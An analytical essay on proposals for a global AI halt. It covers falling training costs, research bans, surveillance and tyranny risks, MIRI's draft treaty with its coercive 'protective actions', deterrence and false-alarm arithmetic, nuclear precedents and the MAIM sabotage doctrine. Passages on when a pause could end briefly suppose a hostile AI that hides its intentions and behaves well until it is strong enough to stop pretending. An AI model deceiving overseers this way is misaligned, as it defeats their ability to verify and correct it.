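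Progress may have sped up since then. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This finding covers one company's overall progress and does not measure the compute needed for a fixed result. But if the compute needed also fell at twice the earlier rate, it would drop ninefold each year and halve in less than four months. A halt would remove some of this acceleration by denying researchers chips for experiments. But ordinary users would keep the existing models, and some might use them to look for better algorithms.

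Even the threefold rate would quickly undermine the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen unmonitored H100s. To give the same protection, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and about one after two and a half. Scher and colleagues accept this, writing that any "non-draconian" system of verification could last only a few years under such progress, because widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Their plan for a halt is the most detailed, yet they agree with one of its best-known critics about what happens if research continues.

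### Slowing both trends

The MIRI draft would ban research into better training methods and better AI chips to avoid this outcome. The table shows how much each ban could matter, starting from a cost of $1 million. The last column shows how long the cost would take to fall a thousandfold, whether from $1 million to $1,000 or from $1 billion to $1 million. Nobody has tried a worldwide ban on AI research, so the five-year halving time is only an assumption.

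| Policy | Chip prices halve every | Compute needed halves every | Cost after ten years | Time to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bans, Barnett's rates | 2.5 years | 9 months | $6 | 6 years |
| No bans, newer estimate | 2.5 years | 7.6 months | $1 | 5 years |
| Chip prices frozen | Never | 7.6 months | $17 | 6 years |
| Algorithm research slowed | 2.5 years | 5 years | $16,000 | 17 years |
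| Chip prices frozen and research slowed | Never | 5 years | $250,000 | 50 years |

Freezing chip prices would achieve almost nothing by itself, because better algorithms account for most of the fall in training costs. A treaty that controlled hardware but not research would become ineffective within a few years. With both hardware and research bans in place, a training run that costs $1 billion today would still cost $250 million after ten years, and governments would have some chance of detecting the chips and electricity it needed.

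A freeze on chip prices is fairly plausible. Barnett suggests that even if a ban made computing hardware 1,000% more expensive, a decade of ordinary progress could bring the price back down. But one commenter on his post pointed out that a tenfold price rise would discourage companies from developing new chips, since large profits pay for each new generation. This is a good objection, because a manufacturer would hardly spend billions on a faster AI chip that it could not legally sell. However, AI chips sell for much more than they cost to make, so prices could still drop considerably even if the chips did not improve.

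Existing chips also wear out. If a tenth of them failed every year and nobody replaced them, about 35% would be left after ten years and 12% after twenty. Inspectors would have fewer chips to track, but a single year of threefold algorithmic progress would cancel out a decade of wear. The MIRI draft does not rely on attrition anyway, since it lets factories keep making AI chips under supervision. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. They decided against decommissioning because they wanted people to keep the benefits of current AI.

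The result therefore depends mainly on how much a ban could slow research on algorithms. To lengthen the halving time from 7.6 months to five years, a ban would have to prevent about seven-eighths of the progress that would otherwise occur. Barnett doubts that this is possible without extreme measures, because algorithmic progress comes mostly from small-scale work, such as experiments inside AI companies and ideas researchers share online.

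But small-scale work can still depend on large institutions. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Many of them work for companies that would obey a ban, and their experiments use chips that inspectors would monitor. Researchers who can't publish also can't build on one another's results. A ban could therefore stop most of the progress without catching every person who has an idea, so stopping seven-eighths of it seems possible.

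The greater danger comes from rare large discoveries. According to the study that Scher and colleagues use, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a ban had slowed research to the rate in the table, one secret discovery of the same size would bring 14 years of progress at once, and inspectors might not know anyone had made it. An approach outside deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI, might need far less compute still.

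Barnett's argument is therefore strong against a long halt that doesn't ban research, but weak against a ten- or twenty-year halt that does. A halt of fifty years or more would depend on nobody making another discovery like the transformer and using it in secret.

### What the research ban costs

A ban on research would postpone the surveillance of home computers by restricting what people may investigate and publish. Barnett does not consider this much better, because he thinks halting algorithmic progress would itself take unprecedented monitoring and a police force to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech.

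A research ban would affect far fewer people than a limit on home computers, because most people never try to improve training algorithms. Scher and colleagues hope to keep the ban narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI, even if it must be somewhat broad within the field. That may be difficult, because AI shares much of its mathematics with other subjects. A better method of fitting models with many variables could help weather forecasters as well as AI companies, and a cautious university might drop the work rather than ask for permission.

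The ban would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled in 1999 that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its export rules before a final decision. The precedent is therefore weak, but it suggests that American judges would at least take the objection seriously.

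From the New World's *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism* treats restrictions on code as plainly unconstitutional but predicts that officials will attempt them anyway. That might happen, since governments often test the limits of their powers. But a researcher who can sue the government and criticise the ban in a newspaper is not living in a police state, even if the ban is unjust. The ban would become much more dangerous if the government also prevented people from challenging it.

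### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's earlier essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers a more general version of the problem. It compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may also be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example is "easy nukes", an imaginary world in which anybody can make a nuclear weapon from common materials.

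Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would use a destructive technology even if doing so would greatly harm them. Leaving this condition might therefore require much stronger policing within countries and much stronger global governance.

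Bostrom illustrates the policing with the "freedom tag", a device "bedecked with multidirectional cameras and microphones" that every citizen must wear around the neck and may not remove. Computers interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* quotes this passage as a nightmarish picture of what a world government might do to suppress cheap and dangerous technology.

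To stop people from training AI, a government would do better to monitor or restrict computers than to make people wear necklaces with cameras. It could require software that reports long training jobs, for example, or limit how powerful a private machine can be. Greg Colbourn, who defended an indefinite pause in the comments on the post, accepted something like this. He thought governments would at first need to ban only very large concentrations of chips, which would leave plenty of time for people to get used to a "reduced personal compute allowance".

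An allowance of this kind could be fairly mild if it only restricted what shops sold. Scanning people's computers would be much worse, because a computer may hold its owner's letters, medical records and political opinions. Governments would still have the means to do this scanning during a halt, since the AI models of 2026 can already read and sort enormous amounts of text and video, and most proposals would let people and governments keep using them.

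Other critics object to the surveillance even where the danger is real. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom's essay, argues that a panopticon would probably do more harm than good even if everyone knew a black ball was coming, and certainly would without new ways to constrain state power. The Daily Economy's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* imagines that 999 of every 1,000 people doing risky work have good intentions and that some of them will make medical breakthroughs. Nearly all the monitoring would then fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

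Governments can also defend against a dangerous technology in ways other than surveillance. A government worried about engineered diseases could monitor every laboratory, but it could also pay for better vaccines and protective equipment. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Even where defenders would win in the long run, attackers may be ahead for a time. The problem is worse for superintelligence, because the best defence might be another superintelligence, which the halt would forbid.

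### Whether governments would go that far

Nora Belrose opposed a global pause, arguing that governments were unlikely to establish one that worked, and that if they did, the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny to an unacceptable level. Belrose counts such a tyranny as an existential catastrophe, one that would ruin humanity's long-term prospects. A critic can hold both objections, but each weakens the other, because a pause that is more likely to collapse is less likely to produce a lasting tyranny.

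Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar point in the comments on Matthew Barnett's post. He argued that even if an indefinite pause would require totalitarianism, advocating a pause hardly makes totalitarianism more likely, because people and states would almost certainly prefer to give up the pause. Barnett replied that he was "slightly baffled" that anyone considered global totalitarianism extremely unlikely. He noted that about 26% of the world's population lives in closed autocracies, that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the twentieth century, and that governments have grown larger and more powerful over the last two hundred years.

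These figures do not quite answer Stein-Perlman. A closed autocracy is a country without real multi-party elections, which is a much weaker condition than totalitarianism, and twentieth-century dictators did not come to power to enforce an arms control treaty. Barnett's examples make it plausible that a state would abuse new surveillance powers, but they do not show that free countries would adopt such powers just to maintain a pause.

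Stein-Perlman's reply works best if governments face an obvious choice between totalitarianism and AI. But with falling costs, they would instead face a series of smaller choices. One year they might have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips from sixteen to five, and a few years later they might have to license powerful gaming computers. Each step would look modest compared with the effort they had already made, and abandoning the halt would become more frightening as AI became cheaper to build.

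Voters in a democracy might turn against a halt once its rules applied to their own laptops. An autocracy could impose those rules without public consent, and many autocracies already monitor their citizens' computers. The halt might then break down first in the freest countries, and its defenders would have to decide whether to tolerate that.

How much surveillance a halt needs also depends on how many people want to break it. Barnett expects the temptation to be enormous, since a country that built AI by itself could become richer than the rest of the world combined. Colbourn replied that this assumes the AI would not kill everyone first. People who believed it would kill them would see building it as suicide rather than a way to get rich, and a strong taboo might make much of the enforcement unnecessary. He compared AI to human cloning, which the world has avoided without a police state.

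Barnett disputed the comparison with cloning. He argued that cloning a person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas training a human-level AI would eventually cost about $1 million and bring larger rewards sooner. AI also uses chips that people need for harmless things such as video games, and few people are as disgusted by a chatbot as by a human clone. He also doubted that everyone would ever agree about the danger, because a hostile AI might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

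Barnett has the stronger argument here, because almost nobody wants to clone a human being, while companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. A taboo would still reduce the number of people governments had to watch, and a visible disaster might strengthen the taboo considerably. Another commenter's first guess was that any world without advanced AI in 2230 would have relied on strong norms and hardware controls. But this commenter also thought it would be surprising if anyone could separate dangerous from harmless computing without monitoring everybody all the time.

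### The nuclear comparison

Supporters of a halt often point out that governments control nuclear weapons without a global police state. More than eighty years after the first test, only nine countries have the weapons and no private group has ever built one, even though inspectors do not search people's homes for uranium. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on a plan to limit the spread of advanced AI, Mowshowitz also dismisses the charge that ordinary enforcement amounts to a "global totalitarian surveillance state", saying that it describes rules that already exist in many sectors.

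Mowshowitz is right about the controls discussed there, which are mainly restrictions on exporting chips, but the nuclear comparison is less certain to hold for decades. The basic physics of a bomb has long been public, but enriching uranium still takes an industrial plant, and no new idea has made it three times cheaper every year. AI chips have a comparable bottleneck because few factories can make them, but algorithms don't, so the comparison holds only while the compute needed is more than people can assemble in secret.

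Barnett uses the philosopher Bertrand Russell to show how fear of a catastrophe can lead a thoughtful person to support terrible measures, but the example is also a warning about arguments like Barnett's. Russell, a well-known pacifist during the First World War, concluded after 1945 that only a world government could prevent nuclear annihilation. He wanted to impose one on the Soviet Union by threatening a nuclear attack, and later changed his mind. His mistake was partly to believe that nothing short of world government could contain a dangerous technology, which is close to what Barnett believes about AI.

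One commenter answered that it is too early to say whether Russell was wrong, because nuclear weapons may spread further and somebody may yet use them. This is a fair point, since eighty years of partial success do not prove that the arrangement will last. But eighty years is longer than most proposed AI halts would need to last.

### Temporary bans that last

Barnett also worries that a short pause might turn into a long one without anyone choosing it. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would restrict advanced AI, with no fixed end date, for at least ten years longer than an unregulated market would. The restriction could begin as a permanent law, as with human cloning, or as a temporary measure that governments kept extending, or it could consist of safety rules too strict for anyone to meet. Barnett's example of the last is American nuclear power, whose capacity has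 barely grown since 1990, though one commenter blamed high costs and poor project management more than regulation.

His best-known case is Germany. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government suspended a recent extension of its nuclear plants' operating lives for three months, and that summer parliament voted to close all of them by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023. This shows that a pause can outlive its official purpose. But Germany had already decided in 2002 to give up nuclear power and had reversed that decision only a few months before the accident, so the moratorium returned the country to an older policy that many voters had supported all along.

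Other moratoria ended quickly, including two that Barnett himself cites. Biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules. In 2014, the American government paused funding for certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause three years later.

He also lists the 1958 nuclear test moratorium among those that became permanent. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water while allowing them underground. So a moratorium can collapse before it becomes law, and the law that follows may be narrower than the moratorium.

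An AI pause may nevertheless be unusually difficult to end. If officials require proof that a new system is safe, developers may never be able to supply it, because a system might hide its intentions even under close examination. A longer pause would also create a larger overhang, which would make governments more nervous about ending the pause. People who had kept their jobs because of the pause would lobby to extend it.

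Bostrom adds a psychological reason. Each time the date for launching superintelligence arrived, leaders might put it off, as a person who has decided to swim puts off entering cold water, because the discomfort is immediate and the pleasure comes later. Even perfectly consistent leaders could delay indefinitely if they were never very old or very sick, since such people have the most to gain by waiting. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but the danger is greater when a single international body has broad discretion over timing. The MIRI draft would create roughly that kind of body.

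Barnett takes the worry further and imagines a world government so stable that after some centuries its citizens regard a lack of progress as natural, though he does not find this very plausible. A more realistic concern is that the habits of a police state would outlast the pause. Barnett notes that decades after reunification, people in eastern Germany still vote differently from people in the west. The comparison is loose, since communist rule changed nearly every part of East German life, but a generation that grew up with monitored computers might well accept monitoring for other purposes.

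### Deciding when to stop

Clear conditions for ending a halt would reduce this risk. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest what that might mean:

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) with a record of solving problems over several years;
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence;
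- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project that would develop advanced AI with due caution.

World leaders could add conditions for ending the halt, about unemployment, concentrated power or international stability. Each new condition would give somebody another reason to keep the halt in place. A requirement to solve unemployment might never be met, as no large economy has done so for long.

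The condition about consensus is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument for a halt. Scher and colleagues believe that researchers would have only one chance to test their methods on an AI capable of taking over the world, because they could not recover from a failure. If so, success with weaker systems could not settle whether the methods would work on a stronger one. Barnett expects that there will always be many people who say more research is needed. On these assumptions, governments would end the halt only by accepting a risk that some experts still thought too high.

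David Manheim's proposal in the 2023 debate avoids part of the problem. He wanted to restrict dangerous systems permanently and permit particular kinds of AI as experts concluded they were safe. He compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing the laboratory work that makes better power stations possible. Barnett did not object to permanent rules against dangerous AI, provided people knew how to write them. The halt could then end gradually, without anyone having to declare superintelligence safe on a particular day. But officials would still need a way to tell which systems were dangerous.

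An expiry date would be a simpler safeguard. If the agreement ended after five years unless every major party renewed it, inaction would end the halt. Scher and colleagues would probably consider this reckless, since they think the technical problem could take decades. They discuss a faster plan, in which AI systems would do many years' worth of safety research during a short pause, and conclude that it might work but would be an irresponsible gamble.

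Stein-Perlman held that most of the benefit of pushing for a pause does not come from making an indefinite one more likely, and Bostrom's models mostly favour short pauses. By the formula, the cost of a $1 billion training run would fall to about $64 million over two years, even with no research ban. A project of that size would still need more than a thousand chips, so governments would not have to inspect homes. For someone who thinks safety work needs thirty years, the research ban and its drawbacks are much harder to avoid.

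### Tyranny without a halt

Fear of tyranny also gives people a reason to support a halt. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression among the dangers of advanced AI, because any of them might help a small group gain extreme power. Dictators have always needed many soldiers, officials and informers, who sometimes refuse to obey. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI would need far fewer of them.

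Barnett grants that there is "a decent argument" for preventing AI on these grounds, but considers it self-defeating to build a totalitarian state to stop totalitarianism. This is a good objection to enforcing a halt after AI has become cheap enough to train at home. It has much less force against a halt of a few years enforced by inspecting large data centres, which would require no such state. It also leaves open what happens if governments never halt AI and the systems become cheap anyway. If those systems were as dangerous as a black ball, states would have the same reason to watch everyone's computers, and more powerful AI to do it with.

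## Coercion against countries that refuse or cheat

Inspections and research bans work only where a government accepts them. A coalition seeking a lasting halt would also have to deal with countries that never join and members that cheat or leave. Critics expect such a coalition to end up using force, and MIRI's draft agreement explicitly provides for it.

### Why a coalition cannot ignore outsiders

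In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States halted alone, and that the next developer might need a couple of years if both countries stopped but let everyone else continue. Nobody knows how long it would then take to get from the frontier to superintelligence.

Most treaties do some good even if a few countries stay out. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), North Korea left it, and all four built nuclear weapons. People still usually count the treaty as a success, because more countries would probably have the bomb without it. MIRI does not think a halt could survive even one such exception. An earlier version of its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. That comparison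 assumes nobody could control the system. Someone who expects a rogue project to produce a powerful but obedient AI could see it as more like another country getting the bomb, which is dangerous but does not make the treaty pointless.

Countries outside a coalition could also weaken it long before their own AI projects succeeded. In a post on countries that refuse to join, MIRI's governance team points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of researchers who moved abroad could greatly strengthen a foreign project. Companies in member states might secretly send their research to the same countries. Firms that stayed would have to compete with foreign firms that didn't pay for inspectors, and would lobby their governments to leave the coalition. Better algorithms discovered abroad would reduce the number of chips a secret project needed.

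The draft therefore forbids citizens of member countries from funding, teaching or hosting banned research anywhere in the world. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they emigrate, though it would also pay former AI developers to do safer work. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and could not sell AI services to members.

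Refusing to sell chips may be the coalition's best tool. American companies design most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their smallest features. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, security researcher Muhammad Amir doubts that this gives governments enough leverage, because inspectors can examine a centrifuge plant, but the data, algorithms, chips and talent behind AI are spread across the world economy. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing advanced chips for a Huawei phone within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls.

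This example shows that export controls cannot stop China, which has a huge electronics industry and a government determined to replace foreign suppliers. It is much weaker evidence about the other countries that might defy a halt. If the United States and China both wanted a halt, almost every remaining country would depend on them or their allies for chips, and the coalition might rarely need to do anything harsher than refuse to sell them. But if either power refused, the coalition would have to coerce a state with nuclear weapons.

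### The ladder of protective actions

"Protective actions" is the MIRI draft's name for measures against a prohibited project. They become steadily harsher:

- The coalition begins with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- If these fail, members may sabotage the project with cyberattacks.
- They may then seize its chips or disable its facilities.
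- In extreme cases they may destroy the hardware by military action.

The draft sets conditions on these powers. A member needs credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence or is about to, and its response must be necessary and proportionate. The member must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the threat as a pretext for seizing territory or changing a government. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

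However, any member may act without asking the others, and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. If the council decides by consensus, as it does for challenge inspections, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The earlier draft had a council of 15 states that decided most matters by majority vote, so it protected better against misuse by a great power.

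The promise not to retaliate also doesn't bind countries outside the agreement, because they never made it. Scher and colleagues base the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and many governments would reject the argument if the data centre were theirs.

The timetable may also lead members to use force. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could complete a forbidden training run in 2.3 days. The draft lets members skip the gentler measures in an emergency, and a government that suspected such a cluster could plausibly call almost any case an emergency.

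### Leaving the agreement

Under a standard treaty clause, a member may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must put its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under the coalition's control or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

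This leaves very little of the right to withdraw. A government that was just tired of inspections would have to give up the chips its hospitals and banks used for permitted AI, and might be better off staying in and cheating. A government that wanted to build superintelligence would be unlikely to spend a year dismantling the machines it needed. It would mainly learn from the clause how the others were likely to respond.

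Scher and colleagues concede that their conditions go beyond any they could find in earlier treaties. They mention stronger options, such as giving the United States and China switches to permanently shut down each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. These might make an airstrike unnecessary, but they would also give a rival power control over much of a country's computing before anyone had broken a rule.

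### When a threat deters

A coalition would prefer never to carry out its threats. In the simplest model of deterrence, a state holds back when

chance of being stopped × penalty > chance of success × gain.

The penalty includes everything the state would lose, such as trade, hardware and perhaps lives. Suppose a project either succeeds or gets stopped. If the gain from success equals the penalty, the coalition needs a better than 50% chance of stopping the project to deter the state. If the gain is ten times the penalty, it needs more than 91%, and if the gain is a hundred times the penalty, more than 99%.

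Advanced AI could easily produce ratios like these. If a country that now produces 2% of the world's output came to outproduce everyone else combined, as Matthew Barnett imagines, it could gain about 48 times its present output. Even if sanctions destroyed its present economy for as long as the gain would have lasted, they would deter the country only if the coalition had at least about a 98% chance of stopping the project. Real leaders may be more cautious than the formula implies, since they could lose power after a failed gamble, but fear of a rival could make them more reckless.

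The coalition can strengthen deterrence by making a project more likely to fail or by making the punishment worse. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay on deterrence and AI, describes the first approach as generally more stable, because punishment can escalate into a wider conflict. But sabotage may only delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay therefore recommends setting the threshold for action much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A project that can't obtain chips has almost no chance of success, whatever its government expects to gain.

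The gain also depends on how dangerous the government thinks the technology is. Suppose it values a successful superintelligence at 100 and a catastrophe at −1,000. If d is the chance of catastrophe, the expected gain is

100 × (1 − d) − 1,000 × d,

which falls to zero when d is about 9%. A government that put the risk at 10% would have no reason to build the system, even if nobody threatened it. One that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would need no deterring at all.

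This calculation works only if the government expects others to hold back as well. If a rival is going to build the same system anyway, restraint does not prevent the catastrophe, and getting there first may seem safer. Proof that the rival has stopped could then do more than a threat to persuade the government to stop. The states that a coalition would have to threaten are mainly those that think the danger is exaggerated, and Scher and colleagues say this is why they want military action available. They are proposing to use force against people who sincerely disagree about the risk, so they need very good evidence that they are right.

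### False alarms

A coalition would also need to know which sites to act against. Suppose that intelligence services have a list of 100 suspicious sites, of which two contain prohibited programmes. Their test correctly identifies 90% of real programmes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless sites. On average it produces

2 × 0.9 = 1.8 correct alarms and 98 × 0.05 = 4.9 false ones.

So 4.9 out of 6.7 alarms, or about 73%, are false. This happens even though the test is fairly accurate, because there are 49 harmless sites for every real programme. If the coalition attacked every flagged site, it would destroy nearly three harmless sites for each real programme it hit.

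It could require a second check before acting. The table assumes that this check is as accurate as the first and that the two checks' errors are independent.

| Evidence required | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Chance of missing at least one programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1.8 | 4.9 | 73% | 19% |
| Two checks | 1.6 | 0.2 | 13% | 34% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but makes it much more likely that a programme escapes. This would be an excellent trade for most kinds of arms control, but it is harder for MIRI to accept because MIRI believes that a single missed project could kill everyone. A coalition will be willing to hit more innocent sites if it is more afraid of a single failure.

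The best second check is a site visit. Members must admit inspectors, but countries outside the agreement have not agreed to let them in, so the coalition would be least able to correct its mistakes where it was most likely to use force.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 shows how badly the second check can fail. The American and British governments justified the war mainly by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors had been back in the country since November 2002, and shortly before the invasion the IAEA reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The American-led search team later concluded that Iraq had ended that programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of banned weapons. Much of the evidence for mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who eventually admitted inventing his story.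 Several intelligence reports had repeated it, which made it look independently confirmed.

Among their precedents for protective actions, Scher and colleagues cite the UN's disarmament of Iraq after 1991 and the American and British bombing of 1998, but they leave out the 2003 invasion. That case is more instructive because inspectors had correctly reported that they found no weapons of mass destruction, and the governments went to war anyway. Suspected AI projects might be even harder to judge. The mobile weapons laboratories described by the informant Curveball did not exist, whereas a suspicious data centre would contain real chips, and governments would argue over what they were computing. However, destroying a building is a much smaller act than invading a country, and the draft would forbid an invasion to replace a government.

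North Korea shows the limits of sanctions. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea kept building weapons. MIRI's post presents this as a good example of how the world can respond when a state breaks a norm. Scher and colleagues more accurately admit that the penalties were not enough. The American government had considered a stronger measure in 1994, bombing North Korea's main reactor site, but that risked a war that could have killed enormous numbers of people in South Korea.

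North Korea could mine its own uranium and build its own reactor for its nuclear programme, but it can't make advanced AI chips and would have to smuggle in thousands of them for an AI project. That should make a similar state easier to stop, at least until better algorithms reduce the number of chips required. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for twenty years, but under MIRI's assumptions, the coalition could not live with the result of failing to stop an AI project.

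Iran has faced almost every measure on the ladder. In 2015, after UN sanctions and Stuxnet, it accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from most of the sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not allowed inspectors back to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026), and has not explained what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, the day the bombing began. In November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether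 it held nuclear material (Al-Monitor, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). At the end of that month, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation again rejected the demands for inspections and called for condemnation of the strikes (ANI, *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes*, 2026).

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a far larger war, killing Iran's supreme leader, and Iran blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. American officials cited both the nuclear programme and regime change as reasons for the war. This escalation casts doubt on the draft's promise that members would attack only the prohibited project and then stop. It does not prove that limited strikes always lead to unlimited ones, because other causes contributed, including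 Iran's massacre of protesters.

The bombing delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran still has no known nuclear weapon. But it also caused inspectors to lose track of material they had previously been able to measure. Something similar could happen with AI. A large cluster of chips would be harder to hide than a few hundred kilograms of uranium because it needs steady electricity and cooling, but a finished model fits on a few disks. An airstrike on a data centre is therefore useful mainly before training ends, so the coalition would feel pressure to attack early, when its evidence was weakest.

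### Yudkowsky and the rogue data centre

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal to use force in *TIME* in March 2023. He called for an international moratorium on large training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement broke it. He argued that governments should fear a war between nations less than a violation of the moratorium, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

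Yudkowsky was describing how states would enforce a treaty, and hoped that a believable threat would make the strike unnecessary, but many readers took his words as a call for war. Strikes of this kind have drawn wide condemnation even when aimed at nuclear programmes. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and many countries condemned the American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The MIRI draft is a more careful version of Yudkowsky's idea, with sanctions first and a public explanation of every attack.

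The proposal follows fairly directly from Yudkowsky's beliefs. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, even a nuclear war would be the lesser disaster, because some people would survive it. The case is much weaker for someone less certain. Suppose a real programme has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the coalition relies on a single check, only 27% of its alarms point to a real programme, so the average target carries a risk of about 13%. If a real programme had only a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, that risk would be less than 3%, and a strike on a nuclear-armed country might well create a comparable danger.

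Such a threat is also hard to make believable. A coalition might bomb a data centre in a small country, but few leaders would expect it to bomb one in the United States or China. The proposal is therefore most convincing as a way for those two powers to stop a weaker defector, but their control of chips would make bombing least necessary in that case.

### Sabotage without a treaty

Critics who object to this violence usually compare it with a world in which AI development continues peacefully. Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang questioned that comparison in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that rival states would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects even without an agreement. Each country would have a reason to attack first, because a rival that built superintelligence might dominate every other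 country or lose control of it and destroy them.

They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would begin with covert sabotage and could move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains that keeping the standoff stable would require clear rules about escalation, openness about AI facilities, and data centres built away from cities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI, also considers a regime of threatened sabotage a possible default. Such a regime would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

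Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes that countries could reliably observe one another's progress. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a line that no state should cross. MIRI replies in its essay on deterrence that automation advances gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act, and that the last steps might happen too fast for anyone to respond.

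*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks, deterrence by sabotage would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Wildeford also rejects the plan in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into permanent dominance, and that the right measures could stabilise the standoff.

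Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will try to sabotage each other, and hope that the threat will keep the peace. Most of the criticism addresses the hope rather than the prediction. If sabotage is likely but does not deter anyone, continuing development is more dangerous than its supporters think. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed their AI projects without stopping them.

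The prediction could be wrong. The same essay, written in 2025, asks why the two countries had done nothing more drastic than restrict exports. Perhaps their leaders did not believe superintelligence was close, or would never risk a war over it. If so, a halt would be the only option that required force.

If the prediction is right, however, both options could lead to the use of force, and the confrontation may be more dangerous without a treaty. Without a treaty, two nuclear powers would be attacking each other's most valuable projects late in development, with no agreed rules and no inspectors to correct a false alarm. If both powers supported a halt, they would mostly act together against weaker states that lacked chips. But if one of them joined reluctantly and then broke the agreement, they would end up in the same confrontation as without a treaty.

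## Which baseline decides what counts as doing nothing

Anyone who blames an AI halt for the force it would need, or blames the lack of a halt for the sabotage that might follow, is comparing one course of events with another, which serves as the baseline. The claim that stopping AI is the active option has no definite meaning until someone chooses a baseline.

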